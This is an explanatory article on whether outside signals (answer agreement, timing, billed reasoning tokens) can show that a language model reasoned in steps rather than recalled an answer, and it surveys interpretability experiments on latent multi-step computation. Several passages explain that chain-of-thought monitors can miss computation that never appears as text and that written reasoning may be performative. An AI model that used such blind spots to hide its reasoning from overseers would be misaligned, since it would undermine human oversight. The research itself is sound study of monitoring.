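# Can outputs alone show whether a language model deliberated or answered by reflex?

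## What counts as a deliberated answer, and what can an outsider observe?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It may work through a problem in stages, with each stage using the result of the one before, or it may produce the answer at once because the question closely resembles something in its training data. Both processes can produce identical text.

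The difference between a deliberated answer and a recalled one matters to anyone who relies on the answer. A recalled answer may be correct, but it gives little reason to expect that the model can solve the same problem with different numbers. The difference also matters for safety, since some monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of what it is about to do, and they can miss computation that happens outside that text. Most users have only black-box signals, which can be measured without access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) or its internal states. These include whether repeated answers agree, how long an answer took, and how many tokens the provider billed. Whether such signals can separate deliberated answers from recalled ones depends on how the two are defined.

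### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the network runs once over all the text so far, in what is called a forward pass. The text goes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below, and the pass ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can yield different answers. In the standard design the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many computations a single forward pass can do in sequence.

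Multi-step work can happen in three places. The most familiar is a visible chain of thought (CoT), reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each later forward pass takes this text as input, so it can use results from earlier passes. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mechanisms of multi-step reasoning, describes the written steps as external memory that extends computation beyond the model's layers.

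Many providers withhold the chain of thought from the user but still bill for it. This hidden text, usually called hidden reasoning tokens, is ordinary text. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model produces a special marker that opens an "analysis" channel and then writes its reasoning as normal text, which a parser sends to a separate stream.

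Latent reasoning is multi-step computation in the internal states that never becomes text. Suppose a user names a city and asks for the capital of the country it is in. The country is a bridge entity, an intermediate fact that neither the question nor the answer states. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to complete the answer. Some designs also send the internal state through repeated rounds of computation, which *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls layer-recurrent execution. Such designs seem to be in use outside research. According to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth".

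### When an answer counts as deliberated

Li and colleagues write reasoning as a process with two stages. Given a question x, the model π produces a trace z of M intermediate steps, and then an answer a that it draws given both the question and the trace:

z₁, …, z_M ~ π( · | x)

a ~ π( · | x, z₁, …, z_M)

The sign "~" means "sampled from". Li and colleagues call reasoning explicit if the steps come out as text and implicit if they stay internal. The formula fits all three places of computation, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the trace. A model could produce a trace and then give the same answer it would have given without it.

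To close this gap, we have to define deliberation by what the answer depended on. An answer is deliberated if it depended on several computed steps, whether the model wrote them out, the provider hid them, or they took place inside the network. An answer is reflexive if the model produced it by direct recall, a shortcut or a guess, without computing and using any intermediate result.

Google's developer guide to Gemini's thinking features gives the first problem of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, as an example of a hard task. The problem is to find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. In ordinary notation these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the larger one equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and the sum is 70. A model that works through these steps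 to get 70 has deliberated, while one that simply returns 70 because the problem and its solution were in its training data has answered by reflex.

"Steps" here means intermediate results of the problem. Every forward pass involves many layers of processing, and Pan and colleagues cite work in which even a question about a single fact went through several distinct internal stages. If those stages counted as steps, every answer would be deliberated. The word "using" is also necessary, because Pan and colleagues describe LLaMA-2 models that reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second half of the question. An answer given after such a failure is reflexive, because it does not rest on the intermediate fact. The distinction is a matter of degree when a direct association and a computed step both favour the same answer.

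Whether an answer is correct doesn't show whether the model deliberated. A model can correctly name Paris as the capital of France by reflex, or deliberate through a long calculation and get it wrong because of one slip. A hard question doesn't guarantee deliberation either, since the model may have memorised the solution or may guess. The form of the question is also a poor guide. In one experiment that Pan and colleagues summarise, removing the direct shortcuts from a set of two-step questions cut models' performance by nearly a factor of three, which suggests that much of the apparent reasoning had been association between the first and last items.

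The presence of reasoning text does not settle it either. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, shows Claude finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of its reasoning lists the successive remainders 147, 21 and 0, and the answer is 21. OpenAI, in its guide to reasoning models, shows a model that receives the question about the capital of France and also reasons first, mostly about keeping the reply brief and whether to add a hint of the city's charm. Text of that sort can accompany plain recall. (A related case is performative reasoning, where the text continues after the model has internally settled on its answer.) Combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities:

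| | The answer uses an intermediate result | The answer uses no intermediate result |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning text present, shown or hidden** | Claude writes out the remainders and answers 21 | An OpenAI model writes about tone and brevity, then answers "Paris" |
| **Reasoning text absent** | A model works out the country internally, then names its capital | A model goes straight from the city to the capital by association |

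The examples in the upper row are placed according to what the questions require. Neither company published an analysis of the model's internals for them. The evidence for the lower row is stronger, because researchers have observed both patterns in internal states. Pan and colleagues report that the model forms a representation of the bridge entity when it reasons but not when it takes the shortcut.

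A short visible reply may belong anywhere in this table. In *The Price of Thinking*, a study of what customers get for different reasoning settings, Moon (2026) found that Claude Sonnet correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME with about 10 billed output tokens each, too few to contain hidden reasoning. On the same-numbered problems in the 2026 contest, the model used 755 and 1,627 billed tokens, although the visible reply was still only a short final answer. Moon treats this as a sign, though not proof, that the model had retrieved the 2025 answers. That caution seems right, since a low billed token count rules out a long hidden text but not latent reasoning.

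### What an outsider can see

An outsider may have up to six kinds of evidence: a single answer, repeated answers to the same prompt, token probabilities, timing, usage fields (the provider's record of how many tokens a request consumed) and control over the prompt. Which of these they have depends mainly on whether they use a chat application, send requests through a provider's programming interface (API), or run a monitor inside the company. The table shows what is usually available as of late 2026 and includes two kinds of inside evidence for comparison.

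| Evidence | Chat user | API customer | Monitor inside the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated answers | A few, by hand | As many as the customer pays for | Yes |
| Token probabilities | No | Often not for reasoning models | Yes |
| Timing | Roughly | Yes, mixed with network and queueing delays | Yes, alongside data on server load |
| Usage fields | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
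| Control of the prompt | Own messages | Nearly all of it | All of it |
| Reasoning text | A summary at most | Usually a summary | Full text |
| Internal states | No | No | Yes, if the provider reads them |

API customers can no longer take some of the measurements they once could. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a request can ask for token probabilities or set the temperature (which makes sampling more or less random) only if its reasoning effort (how much the model reasons) is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so their customers cannot get token probabilities at all, while customers of GPT-6.1 Terra still can if they switch reasoning off. Anthropic rejects non-default temperature settings on its recent models. Where the temperature is fixed, customers can still repeat a prompt, but only with the randomness the provider has chosen.

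An outsider also cannot always run the obvious experiment of switching reasoning off. Several of Anthropic's models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, do not allow this. Google warns that the "minimal" level on some Gemini models does not guarantee that thinking is off.

OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar field. The reasoning text itself is mostly hidden from customers. Anthropic has no setting that returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, and newer models return an empty field unless the customer requests that summary. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the exception, since its API returns the chain of thought itself with the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

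A monitor inside the provider has access to much more information. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reviews the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and can stop a conversation. Providers can also run probes, small classifiers that read information from internal states. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that probes now serve as misuse monitors in production, and that they require little extra computation because they reuse internal states the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists high-stakes interactions and deceptive intent among the things probes have detected. Detecting deliberation would require a probe trained for that purpose. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machine has the same access, so "outsider" refers to a person's access to a particular model, not their expertise.

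### What it means for a signal to be accurate

Researchers often score a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a signal gives two deliberated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three reflexive answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each deliberated answer with each reflexive one gives six pairs. The deliberated answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

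The probability that a flagged answer was deliberated depends heavily on how common deliberated answers are, which AUROC does not reflect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are deliberated, and a yes-or-no signal classifies 80% of each kind correctly, giving it an AUROC of 0.8. It flags 160 of the deliberated answers but also 160 of the 800 reflexive ones, so only half of the flagged answers are deliberated. Calling every answer reflexive would also be right 80% of the time.

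The base rate is the share of all answers that are deliberated. If it were 50%, 80% of the answers flagged by the same signal would be deliberated, but if it were 5%, only 17% would be. A user can learn more from the absence of a flag. In the example with a 20% base rate, the signal leaves 680 answers unflagged, and 640 of those, or 94%, are reflexive, compared with 80% of all answers.

### Why difficulty gets in the way

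Providers build their models to reason more on harder questions. OpenAI states that its models use fewer tokens for simple tasks and think harder on complex ones, Google describes the same behaviour in Gemini, and Claude may skip thinking when a request is simple. Harder questions therefore tend to take longer to answer and use more tokens. They also tend to produce more disagreement between repeated answers, more evenly spread token probabilities and more sensitivity to wording, but these three effects can occur when the model is merely guessing.

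This makes difficulty a confounder, a factor that influences both the signal and the thing the signal is meant to detect. If a test set mixed questions like "Where was DeepMind founded?", which Google lists as an easy task, with fresh competition problems, any measure of difficulty would probably have a high AUROC. It could still fail on a hard problem the model has memorised, or on an easy sum the model works out. A fairer test compares deliberated and reflexive answers to the same question, or at least to equally hard ones.

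In Moon's data, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted one 2026 AIME problem five times at high effort, with the same prompt and settings each time, so the question cannot explain the differences between calls. The wrong answers were all cheap, and the only correct one came from a call that cost about 600 times as much as the cheapest. Moon picked this problem after seeing the results, so it shows that such splits occur but not how often.

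### One answer or many

Evidence can support a claim about how a service usually behaves without supporting a claim about any single answer. In Moon's study, 140 of 150 calls to Sonnet 5 without an explicit effort setting reported reasoning tokens. That is good evidence that the service usually wrote hidden reasoning on those problems under that default. It does not show that any particular answer depended on the reasoning. It also does not carry over to other models, even from the same company. According to Anthropic's documentation, thinking is off by default for Claude Opus 4.8. Moon therefore limits the findings to the model, the task and the date of collection.

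In the base-rate example, an answer flagged by the signal is as likely to be reflexive as deliberated. Over a large set of answers, however, the signal can still be used to estimate the share that are deliberated. If that share is b, the signal should flag 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) of all answers, and setting this equal to the observed 32% gives b = 20%. The calculation works only if the error rates are known and are the same for the real questions as for the test questions. Measuring those rates requires answers whose origin is already known, which outputs alone cannot provide.

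## How do researchers find out what computation a model carried out?

Researchers look for cases where they can establish how a model produced its answer, using models whose internal states they can read and edit. A common test is a two-step question that the model must answer immediately, such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". If X is Lyon, the bridge entity, or intermediate answer, is France. The model replies "Paris" whether it first works out the country or goes straight from the city to the capital.

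As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token, and every layer updates these vectors. The internal state is therefore a grid with one cell for each token at each layer. Researchers can read a cell to learn what information it contains. They can also replace its contents to learn whether the answer depends on that information, which is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer.

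### Reading an internal state

To build a probe for the country, a researcher runs the prompt with many cities, records the vector in one chosen cell each time and labels it with the correct country. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector and tests it on new cities. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights and 28 layers. The classifier assigned each vector to whichever of 25 countries had the most similar average vector. At the last token of the city's name, it was right for 32% of cities at the bottom of the network and for 94–96% from layer 8 on. Random guessing would be right for 4%.

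Layer-by-layer readouts need no labels. The simplest is the logit lens, which treats a vector h from an intermediate layer as if it came from the last one. It multiplies h by the matrix W that the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W h)

If the logit lens gives "France" a high probability halfway up the network, the vector there probably encodes it. But early layers represent information differently from the last one, so the logit lens often returns nonsense for them. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final output. On two-step questions, it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate fact.

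Anthropic's researchers introduced a third readout, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They measured how small changes to h affect the model's final vectors and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The readout is softmax(W J h), apart from a rescaling step. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

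### Why a readable value may only be a copy

Neither finding a value with a probe nor failing to find it establishes whether the model computed that value. Shalev Merin showed this for both cases, using a digit that the model only had to copy from the question.

The experiment used ten versions of each school maths problem, which differed only in the last digit of one number (for example, Maya has 30 stickers, then 31, and so on up to 39). Any difference between the ten vectors at the prompt's last token must therefore come from that digit. A "minimal-pair" probe subtracts the average of the ten vectors from each one and predicts the digit from what is left. It identified the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models, and 92–97% in a fourth. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right 12–27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even with about 45,000 training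 questions, the best standard probe reached 52%. The vectors did contain information about the digit, but its effect was small compared with the differences between one question and another.

Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a model with a computation it didn't carry out. The minimal-pair probe could also identify a number in an irrelevant sentence added to the problem, and it identified a colour word in that sentence 99–100% of the time. Every token that Shalev Merin varied left a trace that the probe could detect. Since a sum depends only on the numbers being added, a probe that seems to find the sum may be detecting traces of those numbers instead.

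### Changing the state and watching the answer

Activation patching tests what the answer depends on. Suppose the model has processed the capital-city prompt once with Lyon and once with Kyoto. The researcher takes the vector at the last token of "Kyoto" after, say, layer 8, puts it in the matching cell of the Lyon run and runs the remaining layers. If the model now answers "Tokyo", its answer depended on something in that cell.

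Shalev Merin found that in Qwen2.5-7B this patch changed the answer to the other country's capital for 82–84% of prompts when applied after layers 4 to 12. The rate fell to 58% after layer 20 and to zero after layer 24. Patching in a city from the same country left the answer unchanged 99% of the time. Patching at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect through layer 20 and a complete effect at layer 24. The model seems to hold the country at the city's name and to bring the capital to the end of the prompt only in its last few layers.

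A whole-vector patch can't settle whether the answer was deliberated, however, because it replaces everything in the cell, including the identity of the city. A direct association between Kyoto and Tokyo would produce the same result. A subspace clamp is more selective. The researcher averages the vectors for each country and uses the differences between these averages to find the directions that encode the country. Directions that merely encode the letters of the city's name are then removed. If P stands for projection onto the directions that remain, the clamp turns the Lyon vector h into

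h′ = h + P(h_Kyoto − h)

The clamp changes the country and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Shalev Merin ran it on 1,038 cities for which the model knew both the country and the capital. It moved the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, compared with 85% for a whole-vector patch. Clamping random directions, or the directions for the name alone, never did. This is strong evidence that the model reached most of these answers by deliberating, although it wrote no reasoning.

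The same experiment shows that a probe can mislead. The classifier could read the country at the prompt's last token for 92–100% of cities from layer 12 on. But neither clamping the country there nor replacing the whole vector changed any answers at the layers tested, so the model was using the country somewhere else.

### Separating a computed value from a mixture

Arithmetic is a harder case, because traces of the numbers in the question are easy to mistake for an intermediate result. Shalev Merin studied this in Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model that runs its layers up to four times. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, a friend gives her 30 more, and she uses 13. The answer is 30 + 30 − 13, which has the form a + b − c, and the model never writes a + b. Merin used three tests to check whether the model computed that sum internally.

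To test for copying, researchers compare a probe on the model's internal state with the same probe given only separate codes for a and b. The second probe's score is the "copy ceiling", and only a score above it shows that the model has combined the two numbers. Just before the answer's last digit, the probe for a + b scored about 21 percentage points above the ceiling.

A network can also scramble two numbers together in a way that makes many combinations readable, including a − b. The test for mixing therefore uses twin problems in which the friend either gives Maya stickers or takes some away. If the model computes what each problem needs, its state should favour a + b in the first version and a − b in the second. After removing the copies and the answer, Shalev Merin measured the share of the remaining variation that each combination explains:

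D₊ = share(a + b) − share(a − b), in the "gives" problems

D₋ = share(a − b) − share(a + b), in the "takes" problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

In Ouro's "gives" problems, a + b explained a share of 0.006 and a − b explained 0.004, so D₊ is 0.002. In the "takes" problems, a − b explained 0.008 and a + b explained 0.001, so D₋ is 0.007 and I is 0.0045. The needed combination explained an average share of 0.007, and I is about 0.64 of that. This ratio never exceeded 0.19 in artificial states that contained only mixing, and Shalev Merin set the pass mark at 0.30. Ouro passes, but the signal is tiny. It could also arise if the model found the answer some other way, because a + b is the answer with c added back.

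The clamp tests for use. Shalev Merin ran it on Ouro before adding the step that removes the copied digits. It changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. That effect is too small to establish use, but it is far enough above the random rate that use can't be ruled out.

Shalev Merin also checked the tests on cases where the right result was clear in advance. An earlier version of the mixing test failed to detect a value that Qwen2.5-7B was about to write, so the version described here replaced it. In small networks trained from scratch, the new version also gave positive results at positions where nothing used the value. The mixing test can therefore show that a value is present, but the clamp is needed to show that the model uses it.

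These precautions changed the interpretation of an earlier result. Kudo and colleagues (2026) claimed that models compute sub-answers only while they write a chain of thought. Shalev Merin re-tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with single-digit problems of the form b = d₁ ± d₂, a = k ± b, where the model had to give a immediately. At the last token of the prompt, a standard probe identified b correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. A clamp that left the copied digits in place changed the answer in 28–35% of pairs. Both results suggest that the model had already computed b.

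After the copies and the answer were removed, the clamp changed only 1–3% of answers. But the removal also took out about half or more of the information encoding b, so a weak result was to be expected. Shalev Merin therefore replaced the whole state, at every layer, of all five tokens between the equation for b and the point just before the answer. If the model had worked out b and carried it forward through these tokens, the answer should have changed to match. It did in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when the patch replaced the original number in the equation. The model seems to reread the original numbers, and it depends on them until after layer 23 of 28. This fits either a very late calculation or a memorised table of answers. In a variant of the test the figure was 8%, so the model may still carry forward a weak signal that depends on b.

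### The Dallas case and larger Claude models

To use a clamp, researchers must already know which intermediate value to look for. Attribution graphs can suggest one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million "features" replace part of the network. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or state capitals. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer.

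The graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the simplified copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

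The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path, so the model deliberated in part, which a yes-or-no label would hide. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. The Dallas case shows that a commercial model can do this kind of two-step work, but not how often it does. Anthropic has since released open-source tools for drawing such graphs, so other researchers can run similar tests on supported models.

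The experiments with the Jacobian lens give more evidence about frequency. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8", so the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network.

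The failed swaps do not show that the remaining answers were reflexive, because a swap can also fail when the edit is too weak. In a related test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another, and doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192.

The same paper also shows that much of what a probe reads may matter little for the answer. The researchers built a probe for each intermediate and split it into the part that the lens could express and the rest. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. Whether a model uses a readable concept also depends on the task. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" was readable whether Claude had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it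 or continue the text. Swapping in "French" changed its answers in the first two tasks, but in the third Claude kept writing in Spanish.

A cruder experiment removes the most active concepts that the lens can detect at every token. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude still wrote fluently after the removal and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. If a model gives the same answer after the removal, the answer probably didn't depend on an intermediate concept that the lens can detect. This could help identify reflexive answers, but the lens mostly covers concepts that fit in a single token, so the removal may miss other intermediate concepts.

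### Does one hop follow another?

The simplest account of a two-step answer is that earlier layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it. The patching results in Qwen2.5-7B fit this account, as do results from back-patching, a technique that Pan and colleagues describe in their survey. Researchers take a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier one and run the layers in between again. This can correct wrong answers, apparently because the model had found the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to use it.

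In longer chains, the final answer can become readable before the first bridge entity does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops in GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B. They used a readout called Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a different prompt, where the model generates a description of what the vector contains. On four-hop questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject at layer 5.6. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity came first, at layer 4.6, and the answer followed at layer 10.1.

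Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many associated facts at once and select among them in later layers. An answer that surfaces early would then work like a hunch. To test whether the model relies on this hunch, they replaced single cells of a normal run with cells from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J-6B, disturbing the early layers near the end of the prompt did more damage than disturbing the subject, especially on questions with more hops. It did much less damage in the stronger Llama3-8B. This suggests that the weaker model relies more on the hunch, although noise disrupts everything in a cell, not just the early answer. The inversion shows that researchers can't infer the order of computation from the order in which facts become readable, but it doesn't prove that the model skipped the bridge entity.

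In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented facts. The network learned every fact individually but saw only some of them combined into two-step questions. The bridge entity was readable by layer 5, but on new combinations the network succeeded only when the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training.

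Suppose a model had learned that the capital of France is Paris only as a standalone fact. Its lower layers would handle that lookup. In the two-step question about Lyon, those layers would first have to find France, and the upper layers could not then get from France to Paris. Zhang and colleagues fixed this failure by sending the internal state through the same layers twice. The simple picture is roughly right for this network when it succeeds, but finding the bridge entity with a probe doesn't show that the second step took place.

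Even a model trained to reason internally may not go through every step. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined a three-layer network that takes six internal "thought" steps instead of written ones. On two-hop problems, the intermediate result was readable at all six steps. The researchers then corrupted one of the inputs used to compute it. Restoring the original state repaired the answer only at the start of the internal reasoning and in the first two steps. With four or more hops, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable.

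### The deep-thinking ratio

All these interventions require a known intermediate result, which most real questions lack. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure that works on any text a model generates. It is based on the idea that the model's prediction of an easy token settles in the early layers, while its prediction of a hard one keeps changing until late in the network.

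For each token t, they apply the logit lens after every layer l and compare the result with the model's final prediction. They measure the difference D with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D falls to 0.5 or below, and it counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer lies in roughly the last 15% of the network:

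c(t) = the first layer l at which D(t, l) ≤ 0.5

deep-thinking ratio = the share of tokens with c(t) ≥ ⌈0.85 L⌉

Here L is the number of layers, and the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so a token counts toward the ratio if it settles at layer 31 or later. If 30 tokens in a 100-token response do so, the ratio is 0.3. In an example from that model, words such as "and" settled early, while the answer and the tokens after "=" settled late.

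To test whether the ratio tracks accuracy, Chen and colleagues generated 25 answers to each question in four mathematics and science benchmarks. They sorted the answers into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with each group's average accuracy. Over 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, the average correlation was 0.687, compared with −0.594 for the number of tokens. Each correlation rests on only five points, and those for the ratio ranged from −0.657 to 0.976.

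The ratio may therefore help to pick out correct answers, but that doesn't show that it measures deliberation, because correct answers can be reflexive and the study had no set of answers known to be reflexive. Late settling is also ambiguous. In the direct arithmetic problems that Shalev Merin studied, the answer settled in the last few layers, which is equally consistent with calculating the answer and with looking up a memorised one.

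### Switching reasoning on and off

An easier approach is to run the same model with its reasoning mode on and then off, as open models such as Qwen3 allow, and to treat the first set of answers as deliberated and the second as reflexive. The weights and the questions stay the same, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results.

The switch controls whether the model writes reasoning text, but not whether the answer depends on that text or whether the model deliberates without it. In the capital-city experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote no reasoning, so a researcher who relied on a switch would label all 1,038 answers reflexive, although the clamp suggests that most were deliberated. The researcher could also label reflexive answers deliberated because they come with reasoning text, which may be performative.

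Some experiments test whether a model uses the text it writes. Shalev Merin let Qwen2.5-7B write a short chain such as "b = 5, a = 6", then changed the model's internal representation of the written value of b. This changed a in 81% of pairs. The answer depended on the written step, but showing this required an intervention.

Switching written reasoning on and off is more informative about averages than about individual answers. Without written reasoning, Ouro-1.4B solved 23% of a sample of school maths problems, and Shalev Merin cites 78.9% for the model with reasoning. The two tests were not identical, but taken at face value, the results imply that at least 56 of every 79 correct answers with reasoning were to problems the model would have missed without it. We can't tell from these figures which answers those were, or whether the model used the steps it wrote.

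Comparing levels of reasoning effort is an even weaker test, because a model may write reasoning at every level. The effort setting can also change how a signal such as answer length relates to accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, Chen and colleagues found that longer answers from GPT-OSS-120B tended to be more accurate at low effort (a correlation of 0.50) but less accurate at high effort (−0.96).

### Which internal evidence can serve as a yardstick

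To judge an output signal, researchers need evidence that a particular answer depended on a particular intermediate result. The best available evidence comes from changing only that result and getting the answer that would follow from the new one, while random changes of the same kind leave the answer as it was. Probes, the deep-thinking ratio and the on/off switch do not meet this standard, though they can help researchers decide where to intervene.

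Showing that a model answered by reflex is harder. A clamp that has no effect may have missed the right directions or been too weak. A better negative test replaces the whole state at every position that could carry an intermediate result, as in the single-digit problems. Even then, the model might combine everything in a single late step. The table lists the main tests of this kind.

| Model | Task | Size of test | Did the answer depend on the intermediate result? |
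|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | City to country to capital | 1,038 pairs | Yes, in most cases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | Dallas to Texas to Austin | One prompt, several edits | Yes, alongside a shortcut |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (sizes undisclosed) | Two-step factual questions | 50 prompts | Yes, in just over half to 70% of trials |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-step arithmetic with single digits, answered at once | Two sets of 1,000 pairs | No sign that the model carried it forward by itself |
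| Ouro-1.4B | Word problems of the form a + b − c | 2,000 pairs | Unresolved |
| Six-layer networks trained from scratch | Modular arithmetic | Five networks | Yes, in all five |

The two Qwen2.5-7B tasks come closest to a matched set of deliberated and possibly reflexive answers, since both use the same model and no written reasoning. But the model answered about 98% of the capital-city questions correctly and only 69–76% of the arithmetic problems, so a signal that separated the two tasks might only reflect their difficulty.

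All of these tests use short questions with one or two intermediate results, and none covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The unresolved result for Ouro-1.4B is especially relevant to GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly also passes its internal state through repeated rounds of computation. For answers that follow thousands of tokens of reasoning, researchers have used attention probes, which read internal states without changing them.

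## How much multi-step work can a model do without writing any of it down?

A model may have deliberated even when it gives a bare answer with zero reported reasoning tokens, as the capital-city experiment with Qwen2.5-7B showed. Outsiders can't edit a commercial model's internal state, but they can run a cruder test. They ask questions that the model will rarely get right unless it works through the steps, prevent it from writing any steps down, and count how often it answers correctly.

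### How a no-CoT test works

Testers first have to keep the model from reasoning in text. Some services let them switch reasoning off. If a service doesn't, they tell the model to give the answer in its first token, show it ten or twenty examples of immediate answers, or begin its reply for it with the word "Answer:". They mark any response that contains reasoning as wrong, and they check that the usage field shows zero reasoning tokens, though they can't verify that number.

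Researchers also have to rule out shortcuts. They usually do this by combining facts that nobody has had a reason to combine. One such question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model may well know both facts, but it is unlikely to have memorised the link because hardly any text connects Tesla with radon. There should also be enough possible answers that a model's most common guess is rarely right. Finally, each step has to require separate work. The phrase "17th US president" is so familiar as another name for Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday has, in effect, only one step.

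Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a 2024 dataset of two-hop questions, leaving out questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in training data. When the models knew both facts, the best of them combined the two about 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. Balesni and colleagues used a stricter method, teaching models invented facts through extra training. The models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but not two invented facts learned separately. Using invented facts rules out memorised links almost completely, but models seem to combine them much less readily than facts from their original training, so such tests probably underestimate what a model can do with ordinary knowledge.

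### Two hops, three hops and filler tokens

Newer models do much better on ordinary facts. On a set of questions like the one about Tesla, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, reached 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model tested was at or near chance.

Gemini 3 Pro needed filler tokens to reach those scores. These are tokens irrelevant to the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, that the tester places between the question and the answer.

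| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The network computes a vector at every layer for each filler token, even though the model writes nothing extra. It can use these vectors to process information about the question and draw on all of them when it produces the answer. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but in a standard network it doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because the number of layers stays the same.

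The content of the filler seems to matter little. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition maths problems without filler, 51% after the numbers 1 to 300, 50% after rows of dots and 51% after 300 words of dummy Latin. Repeating the problem several times also raised its score to 51%. A token can only draw on the tokens before it, so repeating the problem lets the model process the start in light of the end. Filler and repeats are part of the prompt, so the provider counts them as input and reports zero reasoning tokens.

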